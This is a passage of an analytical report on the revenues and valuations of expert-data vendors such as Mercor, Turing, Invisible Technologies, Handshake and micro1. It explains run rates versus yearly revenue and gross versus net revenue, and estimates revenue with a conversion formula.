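# Revenues and Valuations of Turing, Invisible Technologies, Handshake AI and Other Expert-Data Vendors

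## What do expert-data vendors sell, and what do their revenue figures measure?

Expert-data vendors recruit and pay skilled people to produce training data, grading and evaluations, which the vendors sell to AI developers. Programmers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and scientists do the work, mostly as contractors. The main customers are frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Scale AI and Surge AI were already large suppliers in 2024. Mercor was tiny at the start of that year but had become one of the largest by the end of 2025. Turing, Invisible Technologies, Handshake and micro1 compete with them.

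These companies are private, and most of what outsiders know about their revenue comes from interviews, leaked documents and estimates. The figures do not all measure the same thing. A vendor with "$1 billion in revenue" may have billed less than half that over the past year, and may have kept only a third of what it billed.

### What a lab buys

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns from a huge body of existing text. Then, in post-training, it learns from examples and scores that show what a good answer looks like. Expert-data vendors mostly sell data for post-training.

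The simplest product is a written answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on the people who do this work, describes the work of a writer with the pseudonym Katya on a Mercor project. Several hundred contractors wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and a long list of criteria explaining what made the answer ideal. A task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training. On her next project she graded real conversations between users and a chatbot, on criteria that included whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used the right tone.

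The list of criteria, or rubric, has become at least as important as the answer. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, explained why in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview recorded in October 2025. A model can imitate a finished example, but a rubric, a question with a known answer or a unit test (a small program that checks whether code works) provides a way to score the model's work, so it can attempt the same problem many times and learn from every attempt. Foody considers this kind of data the most valuable. Where quality is hard to define in a rubric, as it may be in poetry, experts can instead repeatedly choose the better of two answers until the model learns their preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

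Programming had a head start in AI training because a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write tests for this kind of work, according to 凤凰网.

A newer product is the simulated workplace. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) describes how Handshake, originally a job platform for students, builds them. If a lab finds that its model cannot handle an oil-industry task, for example, Handshake looks for people who have done that job and works out what their day involves. It then reproduces their files, software and tools, and adds tasks whose results a program or a rubric can check. Mercor entered the same business by acquiring the startup Deeptune in 2026. According to Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Deeptune's team had spent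 two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on.

Prices for single items are rarely public. In China, a record of a user's behaviour costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) and a work scenario with every step recorded costs up to about 10,000 yuan, according to industry insiders cited in 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). At those prices, 10,000 behaviour records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

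### How a vendor earns its share, and the difference between gross and net revenue

Mercor started in 2023 by matching companies with engineers abroad. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire* that the client in Mercor's first deal paid $500 a week for a developer, and that Mercor passed about 70% of that to the engineer and kept the rest. The split has hardly changed since. In its profile *Mercor*, Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts contractors' pay at 60 to 70% of what customers spend, and 虎嗅网 gives the same range for Handshake's AI business.

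Gross revenue is everything customers pay the vendor, including the part passed on to contractors. Net revenue is what the vendor keeps after paying them. Mercor states on its website that its experts earn more than $95 an hour on average. If that is two thirds of the price, the customer pays a little over $140 for the hour, and Mercor's net revenue is the remaining $47 or so. Mercor must cover its own staff, software and rent from that amount.

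The best evidence on Mercor's accounts comes from financial documents described in The Information's July 2026 article *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, adds that about two thirds of revenue goes to contractors. It also reports that gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, where gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work. If contractors' pay makes up nearly all of those direct costs, Mercor's net revenue for 2025 was a little under $100 million. Mercor, which is raising money, forecasts a gross margin of 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030, both far above any it has recorded so far.

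A rough check supports the two-thirds share. Mercor reports paying its experts $4 million a day, or $1.46 billion a year. If that is two thirds of what customers spend, they spend about $2.2 billion a year, which fits the pace Mercor had reached by the summer of 2026.

Gross revenue is the right measure of how much labs spend on human data, because that spending includes the experts' pay. Net revenue is a better guide to what a vendor is worth, and comparing a vendor's gross revenue with a software company's sales makes the vendor look considerably more valuable than it is. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, raised this point about Mercor's headline figure, but funding announcements seldom mention it.

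### Run rate, yearly revenue and the trouble with "ARR"

Yearly revenue is what a company billed over a calendar or financial year. A run rate is the revenue from one recent month or quarter, scaled up to a year. For a company that grows quickly, the two can differ greatly. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports Foody's announcement that Mercor's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June 2026. A $2 billion run rate means about $167 million in that one month, more than a quarter of what Mercor billed in the half-year.

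Run rates are sometimes carelessly described as revenue. The page for a September 2025 podcast, 20VC's *Mercor CEO & Co-Founder, Brendan Foody* (2025), lists "$500M in revenue" for Mercor, but that figure was a run rate. Mercor's revenue for all of 2025 was about $361 million.

Companies often call a run rate ARR, for annual or annualized recurring revenue. The term comes from subscription software, where customers sign up for a year and usually renew, so one month's revenue is a fair guide to the next twelve. SiliconANGLE's *AI training data provider Turing closes $111M investment* (2025) uses the term for Turing's $300 million, although Turing's business includes producing datasets to order, with no guarantee that a customer will order again. An earlier column in The Information, *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*, warned against treating AI startups' revenue like past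 enterprise software revenue.

Customers can stop buying abruptly. Katya's first project paused two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor told the team that it was cancelled. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and, by 茄子's account, had not resumed it by July. According to 硅星人Pro, Chinese labs have begun to measure how each purchase affects a model, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is bad. Vendors can also gain revenue abruptly. Several customers reportedly left Scale AI in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of it, and SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025) suggests that some of Mercor's growth that summer came from them.

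Customer concentration makes the risk worse. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, so a few purchasing decisions in 2026 could eliminate much of its run rate. The Information noted the danger to Mercor if one of the big AI firms switched to a rival. Mercor expects AI startups and large corporations together to bring in more revenue than the model makers by 2028, and it has named Citi and Ramp among its customers.

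Run rates are still useful, because last year's revenue is a poor guide to the current size of a company that doubles in four months. But a run rate describes the pace of revenue at one date, so it needs to be reported with that date.

### Converting a run rate into a year's revenue

For most vendors only run rates are public, so an estimate of yearly revenue needs a conversion. Suppose the run rate grows exponentially, by the same percentage every month, from *a* at the start of the year to *b* at the end. At time *t*, measured in years, it stands at *a*(*b*/*a*)^*t*. Adding up this pace over the whole year, by integrating from 0 to 1, gives

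revenue for the year = (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a shorter period, the result is multiplied by the period's length as a fraction of a year.

Mercor's run rates and 2025 revenue are known approximately, so the formula can be tested on them. Sacra estimates the run rate at $34.6 million at the end of 2024 and $760 million at the end of 2025. For 2025 revenue, the formula gives 725.4 / 3.09, or about $235 million. That is 35% below the $361 million implied by the documents.

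The error comes from the timing of the growth. A smooth exponential curve between the two endpoints would have put Mercor at about $271 million at the end of August, but press reports in early September put it above $450 million. Most of the proportional growth came early in the year, and the high pace then lasted for months.

Intermediate figures resolve much of this. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Led by 21-Year-Old Thiel Fellow Lands $2 Billion Valuation* (2025) reports that Foody expected $7 million in revenue for February 2025, which is a run rate of $84 million. CNBC's *AI hiring startup Mercor now valued at $2 billion* reports that he gave a run rate above $75 million and monthly growth of more than 51% over the previous six months. Sacra's estimate of $34.6 million for the end of 2024 looks sound, because two months of such growth would bring it to $79 million. SiliconANGLE reports that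 the run rate reached $100 million in March and over $450 million by 10 September. The September figure belongs at the end of August, the last complete month before that date.

| Part of 2025 | Run rate at start ($ million) | Run rate at end ($ million) | Revenue by the formula ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 34.6 | 84 | 9.3 |
| March | 84 | 100 | 7.6 |
| April to August | 100 | 450 | 97.0 |
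| September to December | 450 | 760 | 197.2 |
| Whole year | | | 311.1 |

The total is 14% too low. Using $500 million instead of $450 million raises it to about $327 million, which is 9% too low. The date matters even more. If the $450 million figure is for the end of September, the total drops to $281 million, which is 22% too low.

Two other periods allow a rougher test. For the first half of 2026, a rise in run rate from $760 million to $2 billion gives revenue of $641 million, only 4% above the reported $614 million. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* also cites Foody as saying that the run rate was $1 billion four months before it reached $2 billion, and adding this point reduces the error to 2%. For 2024, Sacra's figures of $1 million and $34.6 million give $9.5 million, close to the $10 million in gross revenue that The Information reports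 for "two years ago". This agreement may be partly luck. The Information also cites Foody as saying that the run rate was still $1 million eleven months before it hit $100 million, or around April 2024. If the rise began only then, the formula gives less than $7 million.

A conversion based on only two endpoints can therefore be off by a third, even when both endpoints are correct. Adding one or two dated figures from the middle of the year makes it much more accurate.

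### Which sources deserve more trust

Figures for these companies come from four kinds of source, ranked here by provenance. Statements by the company or a named executive rank first, because they come from someone with access to the books. Press reports of documents come second, press reports of what unnamed people said third, and analysts' estimates last. A high rank does not guarantee candour, because executives choose which number to publish. Mercor's executives have preferred the gross run rate, and the yearly figure and the margin emerged only through the documents. Foody announced the November 2026 funding round without giving a revenue figure.

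Sacra's figures are estimates. Its latest is a gross run rate of $3 billion for Mercor at the end of October 2026. Mercor had told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year. Sacra's estimate may well be right, but no company statement or document confirms it yet.

Secondhand reports can misstate figures of any grade. 茄子 describes the 70% increase as year-over-year growth. That would mean Mercor billed $361 million in the first half of 2025, which is impossible for a company whose run rate was $100 million in March and around $450 million in September.

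Automated company-profile sites fall below all four grades. Latka, for example, lists Mercor's $2 billion run rate as revenue and ranks it against $300 million for Turing, which Turing reported in March 2025. It also lists 200 employees for Mercor, which reports more than 400. Such sites contradict one another and mix dates and measures in a single column, so they are not a sound basis for revenue figures.

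## How much did Turing and Invisible Technologies earn, and how were they valued?

Before AI labs became their customers, Turing supplied companies with remote programmers and Invisible Technologies took over their routine office work. OpenAI approached both in 2022, and in 2025 investors valued each at $2 billion or more. Their published revenue figures can't be compared directly because Turing gave run rates and Invisible gave yearly revenue.

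### How Turing moved from staffing to coding data

Jonathan Siddharth and Vijay Krishnan founded Turing in 2018 to find programmers around the world, test them with software and match them with companies that wanted remote staff. When it raised its Series B round in late 2020, Turing said its revenue was $12 million in November, up from $700,000 fourteen months earlier. Both figures are probably annual run rates, because $12 million in a single month would mean a run rate of $144 million, more than Turing reported three years later.

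By the end of 2021, Turing's customers included Disney, Dell and Johnson & Johnson, and it billed for its engineers by the month. Turing's margin, like Mercor's, is what remains after it pays its contractors, according to Sacra's company profile *Turing*.

OpenAI came to Turing in 2022 because code in training data had improved its models' reasoning, Sacra reports. Other labs then wanted the same thing. The Information, citing a person who heard the discussion, describes a meeting between Siddharth and several Google managers who had learned that OpenAI had been using Turing's coders for more than a year. The managers asked whether improving Google's models would take 500, 800 or 1,000 programmers, and how soon the programmers could start. Turing had already signed up more than a million developers by 2021.

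By early 2025 Turing's clients also included Anthropic and Meta, according to *AI data startup Turing triples revenue to 300 million* (2025), a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail. Turing told Reuters that one complex annotation can cost hundreds of dollars. Meta had used more than 10 million human annotations to train its Llama 3 models. At $100 each, these would have cost $1 billion, so most must have been much simpler.

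In a company history updated in May 2026, Turing lists three business lines:

- AGI Advancement sells data to frontier labs. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Contracts depend on the volume of data, the number of evaluations or the completion of training milestones.
- Turing Intelligence builds AI systems for other companies, such as software that automates insurance underwriting. Sacra compares this to consulting.
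- Turing Talent is the original staffing business.

Turing's published revenue figures cover the whole company, so they include income that has nothing to do with training data.

### Turing's revenue for 2024

In January 2025 Turing announced that its run rate had nearly tripled to $300 million and that it had made a profit in 2024, without giving the amount. Siddharth said the run rate had been $100 million a year earlier. Sacra's estimate for the end of 2023 is about $120 million, which fits "nearly tripled" slightly better. Both companies' figures are probably gross, because Turing itself pays the developers from client payments.

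Turing disclosed a third figure with its next funding round, in March 2025. Its run rate was $167 million when it and its investors set the price. According to a later post by Turing (2025), that price was based on revenue from the third quarter of 2024.

Cyprus Mail presents the $300 million as revenue for all of 2024. That cannot be right, because the run rate was still little more than half that amount in the third quarter.

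The endpoints alone suggest revenue of $180 million to $200 million. The conversion formula gives (300 − 100) / ln 3, or $182 million, from Turing's two endpoints, and $196 million with Sacra's starting figure. But smooth growth from $100 million to $300 million would have reached $199 million by mid-August, and Turing reported only $167 million for that quarter. Growth therefore came late in the year, which lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on the exact date of the $167 million figure.

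| Date assumed for the $167 million run rate | 2024 revenue, starting from $100 million | 2024 revenue, starting from $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints only | $182 million | $196 million |
| Start of July | $179 million | $185 million |
| Mid-August | $167 million | $174 million |
| End of September | $155 million | $163 million |

Mid-August is the most natural choice because a run rate based on a full quarter's revenue describes the middle of that quarter. Turing's 2024 revenue was therefore probably about $170 million, and $200 million is close to the upper limit.

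### Turing's $2.2 billion valuation

Turing raised $111 million in its Series E round, announced on 6 March 2025, at a post-money valuation of $2.2 billion. Khazanah Nasional, Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund, led the round. The new investors together bought about 5% of the company.

The valuation was about 13 times the $167 million run rate on which the investors based their price, although they presumably expected revenue to grow. It was about 7 times the $300 million run rate that Turing had reached by the end of 2024, and this lower multiple is better for comparing Turing with companies that raised money in early 2025.

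Mercor, one such company, was valued at $2 billion in February 2025. That was about 24 times its run rate that month, a multiple more than three times Turing's. The most likely reason is that Mercor was growing faster. It had been growing by about 51% a month, while Turing's tripling in a year works out to about 10% a month.

### The earlier $4 billion cap

In December 2021, Turing (2021) announced that it had raised $87 million at a valuation of about $1.1 billion. It said it had since opened a SAFE with a valuation cap of $4 billion, and that investors wanted to put in more than it was offering to take. Some descriptions of Turing wrongly give the $4 billion cap as its valuation.

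A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, lets an investor pay now and receive shares in a later funding round. The cap is the highest company value at which the money turns into shares. If the next round valued Turing at $8 billion, an investor with a SAFE under its $4 billion cap would receive shares at the $4 billion price, twice as many as a new investor would get for the same money. If the next round valued Turing at $2.2 billion, the SAFE investor would pay the $2.2 billion price, or less if the agreement included a discount.

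So an investor could sign without believing that Turing was worth $4 billion. The cap had value only if Turing was later priced above $4 billion, and the Series E priced it at a little over half that.

The SAFE may have raised only a small sum. Employbl's *Turing.com Funding & Investors* lists a convertible note of $6.85 million after the $87 million round, and BounceWatch dates it to 7 December 2021, two weeks before Turing's announcement. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. A SAFE is not a loan, but a funding database could easily confuse the two. If this note was the SAFE, investors put less than a tenth as much into it as into the round at $1.1 billion. In *AI talent recruitment behind Disney, Pepsi, more*, the podcast host Jess Larsen described Turing as having raised $140 million at a $4 billion valuation, but the $140 million was the total from all of Turing's rounds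 to that date.

Turing's own funding totals are also inconsistent. It reported raising more than $140 million by December 2021, and another $111 million would bring that to at least $251 million, but in March 2025 it gave the total as $225 million. The reason for the difference is unclear.

### Invisible: from restaurant menus to chatbots

Invisible began in 2015 as a virtual assistant service for executives, according to Sacra's *Invisible vs Mercor*. Customers sent in tasks, and the company split each one between remote workers and software. Sacra's *Invisible* cites the example of 15 expense reports filed for about $1.83 each.

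Invisible nearly failed. Forbes' *Control Freak* (2025) reports that by early 2020 four cofounders had left and the founder, Francis Pedraza, had gone back to his early backers for more money. The pandemic then sharply increased demand for takeaway food, and DoorDash was racing its rivals to sign up restaurants. The outsourcing firms that usually copied menus and prices into DoorDash's system had shut, so in March it called Invisible, which took the job.

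Two years later, OpenAI asked for help reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, in the model that would underlie ChatGPT. Contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and the AI developer Cohere followed.

Invisible Technologies reports 2024 revenue of $134 million, more than double its 2023 revenue. Forbes gives the same amount, up from $3 million in 2020, and adds that Invisible made about $15 million in EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), a margin of about 11%. *Invisible at $134M in revenue*, a Sacra article by Asplund, instead calls the $134 million "annualized" revenue at the end of 2024. The company's account is more trustworthy, and a yearly profit figure also fits better with yearly revenue. The $134 million is therefore a more reliable measure of what customers paid in 2024 than any of Turing's numbers.

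Invisible's work was also much cheaper per hour than Mercor's, for which customers pay roughly $140. Sacra counts more than 3,000 Invisible workers in over 35 countries. If 3,000 people had each worked 2,000 hours in 2024, customers would have paid an average of $22 an hour. That is within the $10 to $40 range that Asplund gives for Invisible's historical prices, although the real average would be higher if many of the workers were part-time.

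### Why "15 times revenue" overstates Invisible's multiple

In September 2025 Invisible raised $100 million, led by Vanara Capital, a new investment firm founded by former staff of the private equity firm TPG. Invisible did not publish a valuation, but Bloomberg's *Scale AI Rival Invisible Technologies Valued at Over $2 Billion* (2025) put it at more than $2 billion, citing unnamed people.

Invisible's $2 billion valuation in September 2025 was about 15 times its 2024 revenue of $134 million. But the company was doubling every year, so its revenue had probably grown a good deal in the 14 or so months between mid-2024 and the valuation.

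Nobody has published a revenue figure for 2025, but the conversion formula can show how much the multiple depends on it. Sacra puts 2023 revenue at $60 million. If growth was steady from then on, the run rate was already about $195 million at the end of 2024. At the same pace, it would have reached about $345 million by mid-September 2025, and the multiple would be 6. If growth had stopped at the end of 2024, the multiple would be 10. It would be 15 only if revenue had fallen back to its 2024 average.

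| Company and valuation | Revenue figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, $2.2 billion, March 2025 | $167 million run rate, third quarter of 2024 | 13 |
| Turing, $2.2 billion, March 2025 | $300 million run rate, end of 2024 | 7 |
| Turing, $2.2 billion, March 2025 | about $170 million, estimated 2024 revenue | 13 |
| Invisible, about $500 million, 2023 | $60 million, estimated 2023 revenue | 8 |
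| Invisible, over $2 billion, September 2025 | $134 million, 2024 revenue | 15 |
| Invisible, over $2 billion, September 2025 | about $195 million run rate, end of 2024, if growth was steady | 10 |
| Invisible, over $2 billion, September 2025 | about $345 million run rate, September 2025, if that growth continued | 6 |

Invisible's valuation-to-revenue multiple seems to have risen from 8 to 15 in two years. Much or all of that rise could be because the 2023 multiple uses 2023 revenue, while the 2025 multiple uses 2024 revenue.

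The $500 million valuation is also weakly supported. It comes only from Sacra, and it is hard to connect with a large funding round because Invisible had raised only $44 million in total before September 2025. It may instead reflect a sale of existing shares. Forbes reports that Pedraza sold about half the company to investors when its prospects were poor, and was later borrowing against the company to buy shares back.

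### How much revenue comes from outside the AI labs

Neither company has published how its revenue splits between labs and other customers, but Turing's run rates give a rough upper limit on the share from other customers. If its entire run rate at the end of 2023, $100 million to $120 million, came from customers other than labs, and that business stayed the same size, it would have made up 33 to 40% of the $300 million run rate a year later. The true share was probably lower, because OpenAI was already a customer in 2023 and Sacra attributes most of the growth in 2024 to labs.

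Besides AI projects, the non-lab work includes moving customers' software to the cloud and maintaining their applications, according to SiliconANGLE. In *What comes after the AI coding boom* (Heath, 2026), an interview recorded in January 2026, Siddharth argued that AI adoption across the S&P 500 still "rounds down to zero".

Invisible names many customers outside the labs. It helped the Charlotte Hornets analyse basketball players before the 2025 draft, organized Swiss Gear's data so the luggage maker could forecast demand, and supported a US Navy exercise with unmanned underwater vehicles. *Invisible Technologies raises $100M to make AI work in the enterprise* (Fitzpatrick, 2025) also lists American Family Insurance, Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud business. But Invisible counts Microsoft and AWS among the model developers it has worked for, so their spending is not necessarily non-lab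 revenue.

Customers other than AI labs probably accounted for a small share of Invisible's revenue in 2024. Asplund says the company's total revenue was $3.75 million in 2021, the last year before OpenAI's contract. Even if work for other customers had grown tenfold by 2024, it would have made up only 28% of revenue. The share may have risen since then. Asplund says Invisible deliberately moved towards banks, insurers and other large companies under Matthew Fitzpatrick, who became chief executive in January 2025.

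### What the companies tell investors, and how old the figures are

Both companies avoid describing themselves as suppliers of labour. Turing called itself an "Intelligent Talent Cloud" in 2021 and an "AGI infrastructure company" by early 2025. Later that year, in Sourcery's interview *Inside The $2.2B AI Research Accelerator*, it presented itself as a research accelerator and rejected the term data labeler. Invisible calls itself "the AI software platform for the enterprise". SiliconANGLE's *AI data provider Invisible raises $100M at $2B+ valuation* (2025) describes the company's tools for managing datasets and recording how employees do repetitive tasks.

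Investors usually pay more for a dollar of software revenue than for a dollar of service revenue, because serving another customer costs a software company little. Forbes describes a belief in Silicon Valley that service businesses like Invisible were terrible investments, hard to expand and hard to defend. Invisible sells software, but one of its platform's five parts is an expert marketplace, and Sacra says its gross margins depend on the markup over wages as well as on automation. An 11% EBITDA margin is respectable for a service business but does little to justify valuing it like a software company.

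Fitzpatrick's claim that Invisible had operated profitably "for the past decade" is also hard to reconcile with its near-failure in 2020. Elsewhere in the same letter, he refers to half a decade of profit, which is more plausible.

No newer revenue or valuation figure for either company appears to be public as of early December 2026. GetLatka's *Turing revenue, valuation & funding*, updated in November 2026, lists no revenue for Turing after December 2024 and no valuation after March 2025. The World Economic Forum's company profile *Invisible Technologies*, written after the September 2025 raise, still gives revenue of $134 million. The latest revenue figures for both companies are almost two years old, and Mercor's run rate has since grown from about $35 million to more than $2 billion.

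## How quickly did Handshake, micro1 and newer vendors grow?

The figures for Handshake and micro1 are much more recent than those for Turing and Invisible, and they show far faster growth. Handshake began selling expert data in January 2025 and had a gross run rate of nearly $1 billion by April 2026. micro1's run rate rose from $7 million at the start of 2025 to $500 million in August 2026.

### Why a ready pool of experts mattered

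An expert-data vendor has to find qualified people, check their credentials and put them to work quickly. Handshake had done most of this before it had any AI customers. It started in 2013 as a recruiting site for American colleges. Universities typically pay it about $8,000 a year for careers-office software that enrols all their students automatically, according to Sacra's *Handshake*. Handshake therefore knows where its users studied and often where they went to work. By its own count, its users included 500,000 PhDs and 3 million master's students when it entered the AI business.

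Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, said in August 2026 that 89% of the experts who had worked on its AI projects in the previous month came from its own network. 虎嗅网 points out that competitors without such a network have to advertise on TikTok and Instagram to find accountants and engineers.

Handshake also needed a new source of growth. Asplund estimates in *Handshake vs Mercor* that the company's revenue rose only 6% in 2024, to about $190 million, after employers cut their recruiting budgets. Lord then reorganized the company around AI and laid off 15% of its staff, according to Techmeme's *Handshake, which connects experts with AI labs to help train LLMs*.

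micro1 had no such network, but it had a fast way to build one. Its software interviews thousands of candidates a day and accepts about 1% of them, and it can supply an expert in under 48 hours, according to Sacra's *micro1*. Fast entry has a drawback for the vendors, however. Asplund (2026), in *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, describes the service as a commodity that customers can easily buy elsewhere, so the next entrant can grow just as fast.

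### Handshake's AI run rate

Handshake still runs its job site, and many published figures combine that business with its AI business. The best series for the AI business alone comes from The Information, which cited two people familiar with Handshake's finances in April 2026. Asplund's estimate for August 2025 and Handshake's claim of $100 million after eight months fill the gap in the middle of that series. The latest figures come from Lord and from Handshake's *Account Executive, Data Partnerships* (2026), a June job advertisement.

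| Date | AI business, gross run rate | Whole company, gross run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April 2025 | $5–10 million | | The Information |
| August 2025 | $80 million | $280 million | Asplund |
| About September 2025 | $100 million | | Techmeme |
| January 2026 | $550 million | | The Information |
| April 2026 | nearly $1 billion | | The Information |
| April 2026 | $950 million | $1.1 billion | Asplund |
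| June 2026 | about $1 billion | | Handshake |
| August 2026 | about $1 billion | about $1.2 billion | 虎嗅网 |

A 2025 forecast of $300 million by year-end also covers the whole company. It was far too low, since the AI business alone had reached $550 million by January.

Some of the growth claims conflict. Asplund's growth rate of 1,800% for the AI business in the year to April 2026 implies it started from about $50 million. The Information's sources put the starting point at $5 million to $10 million, which means the run rate grew at least a hundredfold. Their figure is more credible because they knew the accounts. According to 虎嗅网, Lord said the business went from zero to more than $500 million in eight months. He can't have been counting from the January 2025 launch, because Handshake put the run rate at $100 million eight months later.

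Growth may have slowed since April 2026. The run rate rose by about 22% a month between January and April, and at that pace it would have passed $2 billion by August. But at the end of August, Lord still put it at about $1 billion and said $2 billion was in sight. He may have been repeating an old round number.

### Testing Handshake's net revenue

Handshake's AI business had a net run rate of nearly $300 million in April 2026, according to financial data that The Information obtained and 虎嗅网 summarized. This is close to an independent estimate based on the job advertisement, where Handshake states that it pays about $60 million a month to more than 30,000 people. Those payments total $720 million a year, which leaves $280 million of a $1 billion gross run rate.

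If the gross figure was $950 million, as Asplund estimates, only $230 million would be left. The contractors' share is therefore between 72% and 76%, slightly more than the 60% to 70% usually quoted for this business. Both inputs are rounded, so the $300 million figure is plausible but may be a little high.

Based on the advertisement, the average payment is at most $2,000 a month. Sacra reports that Handshake's experts earn $100 to $125 an hour, so the average expert works no more than about 20 hours a month.

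Asplund estimates net revenue of $450 million for Handshake as a whole, including about $150 million from the job site, which has no contractors to pay. Lord puts the job site's recurring revenue higher, at just over $200 million.

Handshake is trying to reduce the human work in its products. In January 2026 it acquired Cleanlab, a startup that finds errors in datasets, and in May it released Gandalf, a program that grades AI agents by inspecting the files they changed. 虎嗅网 reports that in Handshake's own test the cheapest version of Gandalf cost about $42 to run and the best alternative about $422. Gandalf was also slightly more accurate, scoring 0.633 against 0.604 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. If such tools replace paid graders, Handshake's net share could rise.

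### Handshake's AI revenue for 2025

The conversion formula gives about $126 million in revenue for 2025 if the run rate rose smoothly from $7.5 million at the start of the year to $550 million at the end. That estimate is probably too high, because the business started from nothing and only reached a $7.5 million run rate in the spring.

Dividing the year into parts gives a lower total of $100 million. Annualized run rates of $7.5 million at the end of March and $90 million at the end of August imply revenue of about $1 million in the first quarter, $14 million from April to August and $85 million in the last four months. If the $550 million run rate describes the end of January 2026, the total falls to about $82 million. A range of $80 million to $125 million is reasonable, and $100 million is the best single estimate.

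### Handshake's valuation predates the AI business

Profiles of Handshake usually give a valuation of $3.5 billion, which comes from its Series F round in January 2022. Handshake raised $200 million in that round, three years before it sold any expert data. Sacra's company profile dates the $3.5 billion to 2025, but its text attributes the valuation to the 2022 round and puts it at $3.3 billion. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists no round after the Series F, and no later priced round appears to be public.

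Investors valued Handshake at $3.5 billion in 2022, about 47 times the $75 million in revenue its job site had earned the previous year. Dividing that valuation by the 2026 run rate gives a multiple of only about 3, but this compares an old price with new revenue. Nobody has published what investors would pay for Handshake now.

### micro1's revenue

micro1's run rate was $7 million at the start of 2025. The company reported $50 million in September, and by December it had passed $100 million, according to BitcoinWorld's *Micro1's Stunning $100M ARR Surge Reveals the Hidden Engine Powering AI Development*. BitcoinWorld is a weak source, but Sacra's estimate of $125 million for the end of the year is consistent with it.

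Sacra also gives estimates for the months in between: $8 million in March, $16 million in April, $20 million in May and $50 million at the end of July. With these estimates, the formula gives 2025 revenue of about $44 million. Moving the $50 million estimate to the end of August lowers that result to about $40 million.

Asplund gives a run rate of $300 million for April 2026. That is 140% higher than in December, although Asplund describes the 140% as year-over-year growth. It is about nineteen times Sacra's estimate for April 2025.

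micro1's run rate then reached $500 million gross in August 2026. Summaries of TechCrunch's coverage say that micro1 keeps 60 to 70% of its gross revenue, but they also put its net revenue at $150 million to $200 million. These figures conflict, because $150 million to $200 million is only 30 to 40% of $500 million. The 60 to 70% must therefore be the share that micro1 pays out, which would be in line with Mercor.

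Sacra estimates that the run rate doubled again in two months, reaching $1 billion by October. No company statement supports this, and it would be very fast growth for a business of that size. The estimate could be right, but $500 million is the safer figure.

### micro1's valuation and its plan to buy company data

micro1 raised $35 million at a valuation of $500 million in September 2025, as Gülen (2025), in *AI data startup Micro1 raises $35 million at a $500 million valuation*, reported. A year later Forbes reported a valuation of $4 billion. Sacra's profile still lists the old $500 million beside the $1 billion revenue estimate for October 2026, and dividing one by the other gives a meaningless multiple of 0.5.

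In October 2026 micro1 announced that it would spend $1 billion over twelve months buying and licensing companies' internal data. Citi and Hercules Capital are providing the money. The data micro1 wants includes operating procedures, project histories, customer records and accounts of how teams make decisions (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). micro1 turns this material into simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise.

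A company can earn more than $100,000 for a basic partnership and more than $1 million for rare data. At $1 million each, the budget would pay for about 1,000 datasets.

The plan amounts to five to seven times micro1's net run rate of August 2026, which explains the need for outside capital. It also changes the risk, because micro1 may have to pay for data before any lab has agreed to buy the result, whereas a vendor that recruits experts for a particular order pays them as the work is done. In return, micro1 might be able to sell the same environment to several labs.

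### How customers moved after the Scale AI deal and the Mercor breach

Two events made it easier for smaller vendors to win work. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI. A supplier can tell from a lab's orders which skills the lab's models lack, so Meta's competitors had good reason to avoid Scale, and Asplund reports that OpenAI and Google cut ties with it. Then, in March 2026, Mercor suffered a breach, after which Meta paused its contract with the company.

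Asplund credits both events with speeding up Handshake's growth. About eight labs and large cloud companies account for most spending on expert data, so when one of them leaves a vendor, it can free up a lot of money for others. But nobody has published how much of that money each vendor received, and the timing suggests that other causes mattered more.

Sacra estimates that micro1's run rate rose from $8 million in March 2025 to $20 million in May, before the Scale deal, and to $50 million in July. It grew 2.5-fold in each two-month period, so growth did not speed up after the deal, though former Scale customers may have helped sustain it.

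The breach can't explain most of Handshake's growth either, because its AI business had already reached $550 million in January 2026, two months before the breach. Mercor also kept growing despite the breach, and its run rate doubled to $2 billion in the four months to June. Its customers in July still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Dina.

Handshake says it supplies all of the frontier labs, so its customers overlap with Mercor's. A lab that already buys from several vendors can move an order between them without finding a new supplier.

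### Snorkel, AfterQuery and Ooak

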